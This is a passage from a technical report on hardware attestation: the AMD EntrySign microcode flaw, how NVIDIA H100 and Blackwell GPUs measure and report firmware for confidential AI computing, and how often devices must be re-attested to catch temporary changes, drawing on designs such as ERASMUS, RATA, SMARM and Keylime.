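All these version numbers can be trusted only if the processor rejects forged microcode and firmware. In February 2025, Google and AMD disclosed a flaw, now known as EntrySign, that allowed forged microcode to load on AMD processors. Google had reported the flaw on 25 September 2024 and AMD released a fix on 17 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025). The two companies then waited seven weeks to disclose the flaw so that customers could install the fix.

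A manufacturer normally signs a hash of a patch, so the signature check is only as strong as the hash function. In its notice (Openwall, 2025), Google's security team described the hash function in AMD's check as insecure. A valid signature therefore no longer guaranteed that AMD had approved the patch. The team showed that it could create arbitrary patches for Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors, and AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors in April 2025. The affected server processors range from the EPYC 7001 series to the 9005 series.

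An attacker needs administrator rights on the host, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect virtual machines from the host's administrator. Google's team warned that malicious microcode could compromise those virtual machines. This makes the flaw more serious than it would be on an ordinary server, where an administrator already controls almost everything.

Attestation could not reveal a forged microcode patch because the report included the patch level but no hash of the microcode's contents. A forged patch labelled with an approved level would have looked the same as the real one. A customer checking old reports in March 2025 therefore could not tell from the version fields whether a host had loaded forged microcode the previous summer.

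AMD's main fix is new microcode that the BIOS loads at boot. The processor then checks any later patch using a new signature format. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that updating the operating system is not enough, because the weakness is in a check the processor uses early in startup. The owner has to install a new BIOS and reboot.

AMD also released new SNP firmware for Milan and Genoa servers, and its security bulletin lists the corresponding SNP version numbers in TCB_VERSION as 24 for Milan and 23 for Genoa. A verifier can require these minimums in the report, along with the fixed microcode level. The signing key depends on the same numbers, so firmware from before the fix cannot produce the new signature. The reboot also ends every virtual machine that started before the fix, so LAUNCH_TCB should meet the new minimum too.

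The fix complicated late loading. On Milan and Genoa servers with an older BIOS, trying to load the newest microcode into a running system causes a processor fault. Ubuntu warns that on some older kernels, this can also return the machine to the outdated version stored in the BIOS. Newer kernels detect an old BIOS and choose the last compatible patch, from October 2025. By April 2026, Ubuntu had these changes in its 26.04 release and was still preparing them for earlier releases.

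Since version 6.14, Linux has also checked AMD microcode patches against a list of known SHA-256 hashes before loading them. This protects an honest administrator from a forged file, but a dishonest administrator can run a kernel without the check, so it does not protect cloud customers from their provider's own staff.

### Version numbers and hashes

A version number in a signed report proves that the processor accepted an image with that number on it. If the processor's check of the image's signature is sound, the number also shows that the code came from the manufacturer and includes every security fix up to that version. The verifier has to trust that check, because if it fails, as it did with EntrySign, an attacker can attach the same number to different code.

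A hash identifies the loaded code itself. If AMD's security processor had hashed each microcode patch with a secure hash function before the cores ran it, and included the result in the attestation report, a forged patch would not have matched any reference value, even while the signature check was broken. This requires that the microcode cannot affect the component that computes the hash.

Version numbers are ordered, so a verifier can require "at least 24" without knowing about later releases, whereas with hashes it needs a new reference value for each one. AMD's signing keys also rely on this order.

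The two work well together, and Caliptra's evidence already includes both. Keeping reference values for microcode is probably manageable, because Linux kernel developers already maintain a list of approved hashes. If processors also put the hash in the signed report, a customer who had kept old reports could search them after the next flaw like EntrySign to find which servers had loaded a patch that AMD never released.

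## What does a GPU's attestation report say about its present state?

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs report hashes of their firmware and settings, whereas server processors mostly report version numbers. The report is good evidence of which firmware the GPU loaded after its last reset and whether its confidential mode is on. NVIDIA does not document when the GPU measures many of the other values, so a verifier cannot tell how old they are. The report does not cover the driver that controls the GPU or the programs and models running on it.

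The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the company's first GPU with full confidential computing. NVIDIA has published little about how it works internally, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the startup process by monitoring the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver and comparing what they saw with the company's patents.

### From reset to ready

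An H100 can start with confidential mode off, on, or in a development setting that drops the protections so that programmers can measure performance. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, explains that the host stores the setting in permanent memory on the card, and that it takes effect at the next GPU reset. During the reset, the GPU erases its memory and any keys left from the previous customer. It then sets up a firewall around most of its memory before opening its connection to the processor.

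Several small processors inside the GPU take part in starting it. The first is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), whose read-only code checks the signature on the FSP's own firmware. Next comes the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. NVIDIA ships most of the GSP's firmware with the driver, which runs inside the customer's confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues describe what happens when the driver loads:

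1. The driver takes two firmware images from its own files, a small loader and the main GSP firmware, and puts them in unprotected memory.
2. It sends the FSP the loader's address, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader, checks NVIDIA's signature and lets the loader start.
4. The loader copies the main firmware into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.

The host can write to the unprotected memory, so it could replace an image at any time. Replacing it after the signature check would achieve nothing, because the GPU first copies each image and then checks its own copy.

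The driver and the GSP also open an SPDM session and agree on a shared secret. They use it to derive 44 keys, which protect different kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU.

The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key. Gu and colleagues write that the GPU derives this key from measurements of its firmware and a secret fused into the chip, much as DICE does. Their earlier account, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), mentions measurements of the chip's security fuses instead of its firmware. It is also unclear which processor produces the report. NVIDIA's talk suggests that the FSP does, but its patents name another security processor, SEC2.

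When software in the virtual machine requests a report, the GPU returns 64 measurement records and a block of metadata that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses those versions to fetch two signed files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver release and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. Attestation fails if any record differs from its permitted values. If everything matches, the virtual machine can switch the GPU to its ready state, which allows GPU programs to run.

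*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, describes a test of this process on Google Cloud. The virtual machine had to set the GPU's ready state again after every reboot, and the attestation report did not include that state. A remote verifier therefore has to trust the virtual machine's software to attest the GPU before making it ready.

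| Step | When it happens |
|---|---|
| The host's mode setting takes effect | At the next GPU reset |
| The GPU starts the FSP, erases its memory and sets up the firewall | At power-on or a GPU reset |
| The driver sends the GSP firmware and opens the SPDM session | When the driver loads |
| The GPU returns a signed report | Whenever the virtual machine asks |
| The virtual machine makes the GPU ready | After each boot of the virtual machine |

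In confidential mode, the GPU allows only one driver load per reset. If the driver exits, the GPU locks until somebody resets it, so operators keep the driver loaded even when no program is using the GPU. The firmware that came with the driver can therefore have been loaded long after the server's last power-on, but it has not been reloaded since the current driver session began.

### Old values that are still correct

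Some values stay correct for as long as the session lasts. For example, a hospital's virtual machine might load the driver on 9 March and request a report on 23 March. The GPU may have recorded its mode two weeks before the report, but the mode can change only through a reset, which would have destroyed the session keys. So if the encrypted session from 9 March still works, the GPU's mode has not changed. The virtual machine can confirm this directly, but a remote verifier has to rely on the virtual machine's software to do so.

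NVIDIA similarly promises that hardware mechanisms prevent any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). If those mechanisms work, a firmware hash from 9 March still matches the code on 23 March, and hashing it again would add little.

The hospital has to take this on trust, because the white paper does not explain the mechanisms and the hospital cannot use the attestation report to test them. Locking the code would also not stop changes to the firmware's working data, so an attacker might still hijack the locked code, as with Caliptra.

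The firewall makes such attacks harder by hiding most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading all 4.2 million positions in the block of registers that a host can address. About 333,000 returned a nonzero value in normal mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. The researchers asked NVIDIA what the remaining registers do and why the host needs them. They tested only reads, so the result does not show whether a host could change GPU settings by writing to those registers.

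They also found that the host could interfere with a running GPU. The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GSP, but the pointers that track the command queue are in plain text. A malicious host couldn't read or alter the commands, but by changing the pointers it could reorder, repeat or drop them without changing a firmware hash.

### What NVIDIA means by "runtime"

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results its verification software returns, defines the claim "measres" as a match between the "runtime measurements" in the report and those in the reference files. This wording does not show that the GPU hashes itself again for every report, because NVIDIA also uses the phrase for the reference values, which it prepares in advance and so cannot take from the customer's running GPU. Elsewhere in the list, "runtime" distinguishes the reported value from the reference value. None of the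 claims includes the time of a measurement.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud provide more detail. They say that the GPU generates a report while it boots and the driver loads, that a user can request one at any time, and that some measurements can change after boot. They sort the measurements into groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Static hardware configuration | Fuses that control debugging and confidential-computing features |
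| VBIOS firmware | Signatures of firmware stored on the card |
| Firmware supplied by the driver | Signatures of code for the GPU's internal processors |
| Hardware initialisation | Firewall settings and the state of debug interfaces at boot |
| Runtime states | Production or development policy, and isolation between customers |
| Dynamic states | Settings that drivers or other software program |

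The talk defines runtime states as hardware states that trusted GPU software configures at runtime. This definition doesn't specify when the GPU measures those states. The GPU could update its record whenever trusted software changes a setting, or it could read the setting again for each report.

If an attacker changes a setting without going through the trusted software, a GPU that reads the setting for each report would reveal the change as long as it was still in place. A GPU that relies on the trusted software to record changes would keep reporting the old value.

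The H100 has hardware storage for up to 64 measurements, and its firmware fetches the stored values when it assembles a report. The storage also supports extension, the operation that a TPM uses on its PCRs. Given this design, the GPU probably does not rehash all its firmware on request. The design does not show how often the GPU updates the stored values for records that can change after boot.

Researchers with an H100 could test this by requesting a report, changing a measured setting without reloading the driver, and requesting another report. If a record changed, that would show the GPU had updated it during the session. This result would apply only to the setting they changed, since NVIDIA does not publish which of the 64 records belong to which group. Researchers could also modify the open-source driver to log the GPU's SPDM capabilities, including the flag for fresh measurements.

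### What changed with Blackwell

Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that lets SEC2 start the GSP on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, using a process similar to the FSP's. They think NVIDIA is gradually moving the early security checks to SEC2. The driver still supplies firmware after power-on, so the firmware's age still depends on the driver session.

Larger changes affect the connections between chips. On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine that uses more than one GPU must take all eight in a server. Traffic between those GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's GPU interconnect, is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic and lets a confidential virtual machine use up to eight GPUs.

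Blackwell supports TDISP, which could give a customer evidence about the GPU's present state that a Hopper report cannot, because a change to a locked setting would interrupt the GPU's work even if the customer never requested a new report. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described TDISP connections partly as a future option. Without them, Blackwell exchanges encrypted data through shared memory, as Hopper does. Their white paper gives one attestation procedure for both generations and mentions no change in when the GPU takes measurements.

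### Record 9

These records can be hard to interpret. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (lripoll96, 2026), a GitHub issue addressed to NVIDIA, describes a Google Cloud customer's H100 that repeatedly failed attestation in early 2026 after its virtual machine rebooted. The virtual machine used Intel TDX, NVIDIA driver 580.126.09 and VBIOS version 96.00.CF.00.01.

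| Date | Event | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | The virtual machine reboots when Google reallocates it | Fails on record 9 |
| 1 March, 17:19 UTC | The virtual machine starts after a full stop | Passes |
| 2 March, 12:01 UTC | The virtual machine reboots automatically | Fails on record 9 |

In the failed attestation, the signature was valid, the nonce matched, and the driver and VBIOS versions agreed with the reference files. Only record 9, which the verification tool labels "Firmware", was wrong. On both dates, the customer saw a hash beginning with c80a9b62 instead of the expected 4b3ed0f8. Rebooting again did not help, but attestation consistently passed after the customer stopped the virtual machine completely and started it again.

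A random memory error is an unlikely cause because it would have had to produce the same wrong hash twice. The VBIOS version is a more likely cause. NVIDIA's release notes for the 580 driver series list 96.00.D9 as the minimum for confidential mode on an H100, and the customer's version appears to be older. But an old VBIOS cannot be the whole explanation, since the GPU passed after a full stop and start.

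Another possibility is that rebooting the virtual machine resets the GPU less thoroughly than stopping it does, and something left over from the previous session affects the measurement. This fits the reported pattern, but the cause remains unknown. The customer asked NVIDIA what record 9 measures and why only a reboot changes it, but a public mirror of the issue contains no reply from NVIDIA.

The failures show that a GPU's reported firmware state can vary even when the driver and VBIOS versions stay the same. But the GPU doesn't necessarily hash its firmware on request. A reboot reloads the driver, so the GPU could have measured the firmware then and signed the stored result later.

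An operator in this position has no good choice. Rejecting the GPU means stopping and restarting a virtual machine that may be sound. Adding c80a9b62 to the list of accepted values would keep the service running, but the operator would be approving a state that nobody outside NVIDIA can identify. The exception would do no damage if the new hash came from a harmless leftover setting, but it could also hide firmware that should not be there, which attestation is supposed to catch.

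Two other claims that might have helped were empty. "Secboot" should show whether secure boot is on, and "dbgstat" whether the GPU's debug features are enabled. The customer calls the missing values a known issue and gives NVIDIA's internal number for it.

Better documentation would make such cases easier to handle. NVIDIA publishes a description of every measurement for its ConnectX-8 network card, but its GPU reference files use generic names such as "Measurement_1". When NVIDIA explains a mismatch, customers can respond sensibly. For example, some Hopper GPUs fail attestation after a repair that permanently disables a faulty memory channel by programming fuses. NVIDIA has confirmed in an advisory that these failures are harmless and that driver 550.127.05 or later accepts the repaired GPUs. The repair does not explain the problem with record 9, because the customer's driver was newer than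 that and a permanent change would not disappear after a restart.

### The driver, the programs and the model

The "driver" values in NVIDIA's reference files do not cover the driver itself. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reported that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. A reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The report includes the driver's version number, but a modified driver can keep the original number.

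This omission is serious because the driver negotiates the session keys and handles data before encrypting it for the GPU. CENSUS warns that a compromised driver could tamper with the session setup. A malicious driver could also copy a hospital's patient records while the GPU kept producing correct reports about its own firmware.

None of the measurement groups covers GPU programs, model weights or the process using the GPU, so two customers could run different models on identical GPUs and receive the same measurements. The CPU's attestation can fill some of these gaps, because the driver, the programs and the weights all pass through the confidential virtual machine before they reach the GPU.

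| | In the GPU's report? | What attestation of the virtual machine can add |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware supplied by the driver | Yes | A hash of the file, if it is part of a measured disk image |
| Kernel driver | Version number only | A hash of the driver file |
| GPU programs | No | Hashes of the program files before they go to the GPU |
| Model weights | No | A hash of the weights file before it goes to the GPU |
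| Running process | No | A record of the programs the virtual machine has started |
| Programs and weights in GPU memory | No | Nothing |

On an Intel server, the evidence comes from the TDX report, which contains a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, usually its firmware, and four registers that software can extend like PCRs. CENSUS calculated some of the expected values in advance and compared them with a real report. The value it derived for one register from the operating system image matched. Google's verification tool reproduced the hash of the initial contents, although Google does not publish the firmware's source code.

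Google's virtual machines also have a virtual TPM. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* explains that PCR 0, the register usually associated with firmware, does not cover the whole firmware file, because Google wanted the register's value to remain stable. A customer who needs to verify the complete firmware should therefore use the hash in the TDX report.

Boot measurements may still miss the GPU driver. In CENSUS's test, a script installed the driver when the virtual machine first started, so a hash of the original system image would not have included it. CENSUS recommends two Linux features for checking the driver: the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files, and dm-verity, which checks every block read from a disk against a tree of hashes. With dm-verity, a verifier needs only the hash at the top of the tree, which can be part of the measured boot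 configuration, but the driver would have to be on the protected disk from the start.

The same tools can check model weights and GPU programs before the virtual machine sends them to the GPU, and the encrypted connection detects any tampering on the way. Neither report covers the weights once they are in GPU memory, so neither would reveal a bit flip there.

Proving which process is using the GPU is harder. The Integrity Measurement Architecture can show that the virtual machine started a particular program earlier, but not that this program is using the GPU now. A customer can partly solve this by building a virtual machine that can run only a single AI service. The measurement of the virtual machine then identifies the service, as long as nobody exploits a flaw in it.

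### Combining the two reports

A verifier also needs evidence that the GPU is attached to the virtual machine. Otherwise a dishonest operator could present a report from a sound virtual machine alongside one from a GPU in another server.

CENSUS linked the TDX and GPU evidence through an encrypted connection. Its client sends a nonce to the virtual machine, which creates a new key and certificate and includes the certificate's hash in its TDX report. The client checks that report, then connects using the same certificate and requests the GPU's attestation result. This shows that the result came through the verified virtual machine. The client still relies on the software there to query the right GPU, so the TDX report must include a measurement of that software. Intel offers a service that verifies both kinds of evidence together, but CENSUS could not get it to work on Google Cloud in April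 2025.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe a different arrangement for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Software in the virtual machine obtains the GPU's measurements and can extend them into the PCRs of a virtual TPM. A remote verifier can then check the virtual machine and the GPU with a single TPM report.

This is convenient, but it can make the GPU evidence older. If the software extends the PCRs at startup on 9 March, a TPM report from 23 March will still contain the GPU measurements from 9 March, even if the GPU has updated its records since then. CENSUS's client avoids this delay because the virtual machine requests a new GPU report, with a new nonce, each time the client asks.

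## How often must a device be re-attested to catch a temporary change?

Suppose an attacker alters a device's firmware for five minutes and then restores the original. If the device hashes its running firmware at regular intervals, it has to do so at least every five minutes to be certain of catching the change. With hourly hashing, the chance of catching it is about 8%, and falls to zero if the attacker knows the schedule and can restore the original in time. A device that only re-signs its boot-time hashes will never catch the change, however often a verifier requests them. Some designs use hardware that records every change, so a check days later still reveals it.

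### The odds for a five-minute change

Let d be how long the change lasts and T the time between fresh measurements. For simplicity, assume that a measurement is instantaneous and always detects a change that is present.

If the device measures at fixed intervals and the attacker cannot tell when the next measurement is due, the change is equally likely to begin at any point in the cycle. The next measurement catches it only if it begins less than d beforehand, so the chance is

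P = min(1, d/T)

With d = 5 minutes and T = 60 minutes, this gives 8.3%.

The device can also measure at random times, so that a measurement is equally likely at every moment no matter how long ago the last one was (a Poisson process). If the average gap is T, then

P = 1 − e^(−d/T)

which gives 8.0% for the same numbers. The chance is slightly lower because random measurements sometimes bunch together and leave longer gaps elsewhere. The difference matters more to a verifier that wants near-certainty. A 95% chance of catching the five-minute change requires a measurement every 5 minutes 16 seconds on a fixed schedule, but every 100 seconds on average at random times.

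The schedule also determines how long a lasting change goes unnoticed. If measurements are a fixed interval T apart, the average delay is T/2 and the maximum is T. If they happen at random times, T apart on average, the average delay is T, and about 5% of changes go unnoticed for more than 3T.

| Schedule, averaging one check an hour | Chance of catching a five-minute change | Mean delay in detecting a lasting change |
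|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals, timing unknown to the attacker | 8.3% | 30 minutes |
| Random (Poisson) times | 8.0% | 60 minutes |
| Fixed intervals, attacker knows the timing and can undo the change | 0% | 60 minutes, if the attacker starts just after a check |
| Boot-time hashes signed again | 0% | No detection before a restart, if then |

An attacker who has to make several temporary changes is more likely to be caught. With eight five-minute changes at unrelated times, hourly measurements have a 50% chance of catching at least one. If the measurements follow a fixed schedule, that figure holds only when the changes fall at different points in the hour. If the device measures on the hour and every change starts at ten past, all eight escape detection. Measuring at random times removes this dependence on when the attacker makes the changes.

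### An attacker who sees the check coming

Malware may not need to know the attestation schedule to evade detection. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020) point out in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* that it can erase itself when a request arrives over the network. Sending requests at random times therefore helps only if the device starts hashing before the malware can restore the original code.

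A hidden timer inside the device gives no such warning, but how the intervals are randomized still matters. Suppose each gap is a random length between 30 and 90 minutes, with an average of an hour. The chance of catching a five-minute change at an arbitrary time is still 8.3%, and the mean delay in catching a lasting change is 32.5 minutes, much shorter than with the Poisson schedule. However, malware that detects a measurement can then run for at least 30 minutes before the next one. The Poisson schedule has no such safe period, which is the reason to accept its longer average delay.

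Measuring almost continuously would close the gaps, but it would take up much of the device's processor time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon give the example of a small 8 MHz microcontroller and suppose that the fastest malware could infect it, act and erase itself in a million processor cycles. Hashing just 4 KB of program memory takes 3.6 million cycles, so the device would have to spend almost 80% of its time hashing to leave less than a million cycles between measurements. Even that might not be enough, because some harmful actions, such as switching on a motor, take far fewer than a million cycles.

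### ERASMUS: measure now, collect later

In ordinary attestation, the device measures itself only when a verifier asks. In *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017), the device instead measures itself on a schedule and stores the results, which the verifier collects when convenient.

Each record contains the time, a hash of the memory, and a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only somebody with the secret key can compute:

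M(t) = ⟨t, H(memory at t), MAC(t, H(memory at t))⟩

A device that measures itself every hour and reports once a day must store at least 24 records before overwriting the oldest. Hourly measurement has an 8.3% chance of catching a five-minute change, compared with 0.35% if the device measured itself only when the verifier made its daily request. How soon the verifier detects a lasting change still depends mostly on how often it collects the records. If the daily collection falls at an arbitrary point between two measurements, the mean delay is 12.5 hours.

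The records can sit in unprotected memory. Malware can delete or alter them, but it cannot forge a valid replacement, because only the protected measuring code can read the key. A missing record is therefore evidence of tampering.

This argument fails if malware can change the clock. Carpent and colleagues describe an attack that would fill the gap left by a deleted record. Suppose the device measures itself on the hour and malware enters at 12:50:

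1. At 13:00 the device records a measurement that reveals the malware.
2. At 13:05 the malware deletes that record, sets the clock back to 12:50, restores the original software and leaves.
3. At 13:15 the clock reads 13:00 for the second time. The device measures itself again and stores a clean record.
4. The malware returns briefly and sets the clock forward by 15 minutes.

If the verifier collected no records in the meantime, it later finds a clean record for 13:00 and nothing missing. ERASMUS needs a clock that software can read but not set. In the microcontroller version, this is a 64-bit counter that goes up every cycle and has no connection that would let software write to it.

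Carpent and colleagues also suggest measuring at irregular intervals, which the device generates from its secret key. Malware must be unable to read the timer, or it could find out when the next measurement is due. The researchers' formula allows a minimum gap between measurements, and the stored records are unencrypted, so malware could read the time of the last measurement and run during the gap that follows without being measured.

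Collecting stored records took 0.015 milliseconds on a 1 GHz development board, compared with 285.6 milliseconds for a new measurement of 10 MB. Storing records does not make the measurements themselves faster, and an 8 MHz device needed about seven seconds to measure 10 KB. That is too long for a device that might have to react to an emergency. The designers consider letting such a device abandon a measurement and try again later in a longer window, but malware could then abandon every measurement too. The verifier would need some other way to judge whether each abandoned measurement was justified.

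### RATA: record the change itself

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's own design, RATA, does not depend on when the device is measured. A small hardware circuit monitors writes to program memory, whether by the processor or by a component that writes to memory directly. The circuit ensures that any such write will show up in a protected location called LMT, for "latest modification time". Software can read LMT but not change it, and any attempt to write to it resets the device. The attestation covers both the program and LMT.

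Malware can restore the original program, and the program's hash will then be correct again. But restoring the program requires another write, which the circuit also detects.

The simpler version, RATA-A, has a secure clock synchronised with the verifier's. The hardware copies the current time into LMT at every write to program memory. If the last authorised update was on 2 March and LMT holds 16 March, the verifier knows that something changed the program on 16 March, even if the hash is correct.

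Many small devices have no such clock, so RATA-B uses the verifier's nonce instead. After a change to program memory, the hardware waits for the next authenticated request and copies that request's nonce into LMT. If there has been no change, LMT keeps its old value:

| Request | Since the previous request | Program hash | LMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, nonce N1 | The owner installed the software | Correct | N1 |
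| Tuesday, nonce N2 | No change | Correct | N1 |
| Wednesday, nonce N3 | Malware ran for five minutes and erased itself | Correct | N3 |

On Wednesday the verifier learns that the program changed after Tuesday's report, but not exactly when. The device must authenticate each request, because otherwise malware could send its own request with N1 and LMT would look unchanged. The nonces must also be unique, so a single "changed" bit would not be enough.

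De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon added both versions to VRASED, an existing attestation design for the MSP430 microcontroller, and ran them on a programmable chip. The table gives the extra hardware in lookup tables (small blocks of logic) and registers (which hold the circuit's state):

| | RATA-A | RATA-B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra lookup tables, compared with VRASED | 13 | 57 |
| Extra registers, compared with VRASED | 4 | 27 |
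| Lookup tables, compared with the original processor | +1.4% | +3.8% |
| Registers, compared with the original processor | +1.4% | +4.8% |
| Extra storage | 128 bits | 512 bits |

RATA can also make attestation faster. Once a verifier has checked the whole program, and until something changes, the device only has to attest the 32 bytes of LMT, which takes about a tenth of the time needed for 4 KB.

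The security proof uses a game in which the verifier picks a starting time and the attacker fully controls the device's software. The attacker wins by producing an acceptable report for a program when program memory held something else at some point between the starting time and the attestation. The proof shows that an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning, provided that VRASED is secure and the RATA circuit follows a few precise rules. An automated model checker proved that the circuit design follows those rules.

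The proof does not cover physical tampering or attacks that change only data. For example, an attacker who overwrites a return address and reuses existing code leaves LMT unchanged. RATA can also raise false alarms, because every restart counts as a modification. The verifier has to know about planned restarts and updates to recognise an unplanned one.

A valid RATA report is strong evidence about a whole period, from the time shown by LMT to the moment of attestation.

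### What an accelerator would need

ERASMUS and RATA were built for small embedded devices. RATA's targets have a single core, run at up to 16 MHz and can address about 64 KB of memory, while a data-centre GPU has many gigabytes of memory and several internal processors with their own firmware.

ERASMUS would be the easier of the two to adapt. An accelerator would need a protected component that can read the other processors' running firmware, a private key, a hidden timer, and a clock that neither the host nor the firmware can set. Caliptra already provides protected code and keys, but it records other components' firmware only when they load or restart. A chipmaker would have to add scheduled measurements and a way to read firmware while it is running.

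RATA would require changes throughout the chip, because its circuit would have to monitor every route by which a write could reach the firmware, including the internal processors, the host connection, links to other GPUs and the debug interface. RATA also relies on the device running code only from program memory. NVIDIA's GPUs can run instructions from data areas, so monitoring only program memory would miss code that an attacker placed in those areas. The chipmaker would have to block execution from data areas or monitor them too.

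A RATA-style monitor would not detect some attacks on GPU and server memory. A Rowhammer bit flip changes a memory cell without writing to it, and an interposer tampers with signals after they leave the chip. The monitor's record is therefore best suited to firmware stored inside the chip.

It could still be useful for the GPU to record the last write to the memory region holding the model weights. A customer could then confirm, without hashing the whole model again, that no software had overwritten the weights for three weeks. Periodic hashing could detect bit flips, which tend to last until something rewrites the memory.

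### Memory that changes during the hash

Hashing takes time, and memory can change before it finishes. Suppose a device hashes four blocks of memory in order, from A to D, and malware is hiding in D. Once the device has hashed A, the malware copies itself into A and restores D's original contents before the device reaches D. The device therefore hashes the original contents of every block and gets the expected result, even though the malware was present throughout.

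A legitimate update can make an uncompromised device fail attestation. If the update takes effect partway through the measurement, the hash mixes two firmware versions and matches neither reference value.

The safest remedy is to prevent all writes until the hash is complete. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon note that more powerful devices can do this by locking memory, but the smallest devices have no such lock and must stop all other software instead. *Temporal Consistency of Integrity-Ensuring Computations and Applications to Embedded Systems Security*, by Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, addresses the problem this creates for real-time and safety-critical systems, where hashing a large amount of data can take too long.

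Locking or releasing memory block by block lets programs write to some of it while the device is still hashing the rest. The device can lock everything at the start and release each block after hashing it. No block can change before it is hashed, so the hash describes the memory as it was at the start. Alternatively, the device can lock each block as it hashes it and release them all at the end. That hash describes the memory as it was at the end, but malware in a block that isn't locked yet could erase itself before the device hashes that block. The first method is therefore better for a verifier looking for temporary malware, while the second is more useful to a verifier about to release a key.

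| Method | What the hash describes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lock all memory until the end | The memory throughout the hash | Programs cannot write to any of it |
| Lock all, release each block after hashing | The memory at the start | The last blocks stay locked almost throughout |
| Lock each block when hashing it, release all at the end | The memory at the end | Malware can erase itself from later blocks |
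| Random order, locking only the current block | Each block at a different moment | Moving malware can escape by luck |

Random order is the basis of a method called SMARM. The device shuffles the blocks, keeps the order secret, and lets other software run after each block. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026), in *SMARM+*, describe the best strategy for malware small enough to fit in one block, which is to move to another block after every step. With n blocks, it has a 1/n chance of being in the next one that the device hashes. Its chance of avoiding all n steps is

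(1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

for large n. Seven passes, each in a new order, reduce this to less than one in a thousand.

A single pass every hour would therefore catch a five-minute infection only about 5% of the time, instead of 8.3%. Malware that stays on the device has to escape every pass. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026), a study of car control units, makes the same point about its own imperfect checks: the chance of escaping forever falls to zero as the rounds continue. With one SMARM pass an hour, lasting malware would be detected after about 65 minutes on average.

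SMARM needs protected storage for the secret order, and smaller blocks require more of it. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon tested the method on Arm microcontrollers running two common real-time operating systems. Large blocks disrupted time-sensitive tasks, while small blocks used too much protected storage for some devices. One of their improved versions reduces the storage to an amount proportional to the number of blocks. Another computes each position in the order from a key, so the storage no longer grows with the number of blocks, but it takes more time and energy to run.

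Storage would be less of a problem on an accelerator. With 80 GB of memory in 2 MB blocks, the original method would need about 80 KB to store the block order. But it would still suit only stable regions such as firmware and weights.

### Checking a group of machines

Malware can also move between machines. A verifier might check server A at noon and server B a minute later. If malware moves from B to A in between, both reports are clean.

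*TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) presents TRAIN, a system that makes all the devices in a network attest at nearly the same time. One version uses synchronised clocks, while the other has no clocks and calculates each device's waiting time from its position in the network. To handle changes between checks, TRAIN builds on either RATA or CASU. CASU blocks all changes to program memory except authenticated updates and resets the device if anything else tries to write there. The prototype runs on the same kind of microcontroller as RATA.

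RATA can also check a group of devices without starting every check at once, because each report covers a period of time. Suppose reports show that three devices have been unchanged since 09:00, 09:10 and 09:20, and the verifier sent its first request at 12:00. The verifier then knows that all three were in an approved state from 09:20 to 12:00, so malware could not have been hiding on any of them during that time. This would also work for a cluster of GPUs if their hardware recorded when each one last changed.

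### Keylime's two-second checks

Keylime is an open-source system that repeatedly attests Linux machines that have a TPM. Its verifier waits two seconds between checks by default, according to Keylime's *Configuration*. At each check, it can request a signed TPM report, the boot log and the log of file hashes from Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA).

The boot hashes date from the last restart, but IMA adds new entries while the machine runs. If an attacker runs a malicious program for five minutes and then deletes it, its hash stays in the log until the next restart, provided IMA's rules cover the file. A check an hour later would still find the hash, so the d/T formula does not apply.

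The two-second interval mainly shortens the delay before detection. It also gives an attacker less time to restart the machine and clear the log before the verifier reads the incriminating entry. Frequent checks still miss changes to a running program's memory, and the log does not show a file's current contents, as Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns.

Keylime marks a machine as failed if a file's hash is wrong or the file is not on the approved list (Keylime, *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*). The verifier can then send a revocation message to other machines, and Keylime's documentation suggests they could use it to deny the failed machine access to their resources. In tests reported in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected a violation in under a second, and the whole process of cutting the server's encrypted connections took about three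 seconds.

Such a fast response makes false alarms disruptive. Ruffin and colleagues found that unexpected operating-system updates can make uncompromised machines fail attestation, according to *PRA-TLS* (2026). If an operator disconnects failed machines automatically, a routine update could take many servers offline within seconds. Ruffin's team also found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection by IMA. In February 2025 Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Linux developers that IMA may not record a full history of the files a machine has run. Checking more often would not recover any missing entries.

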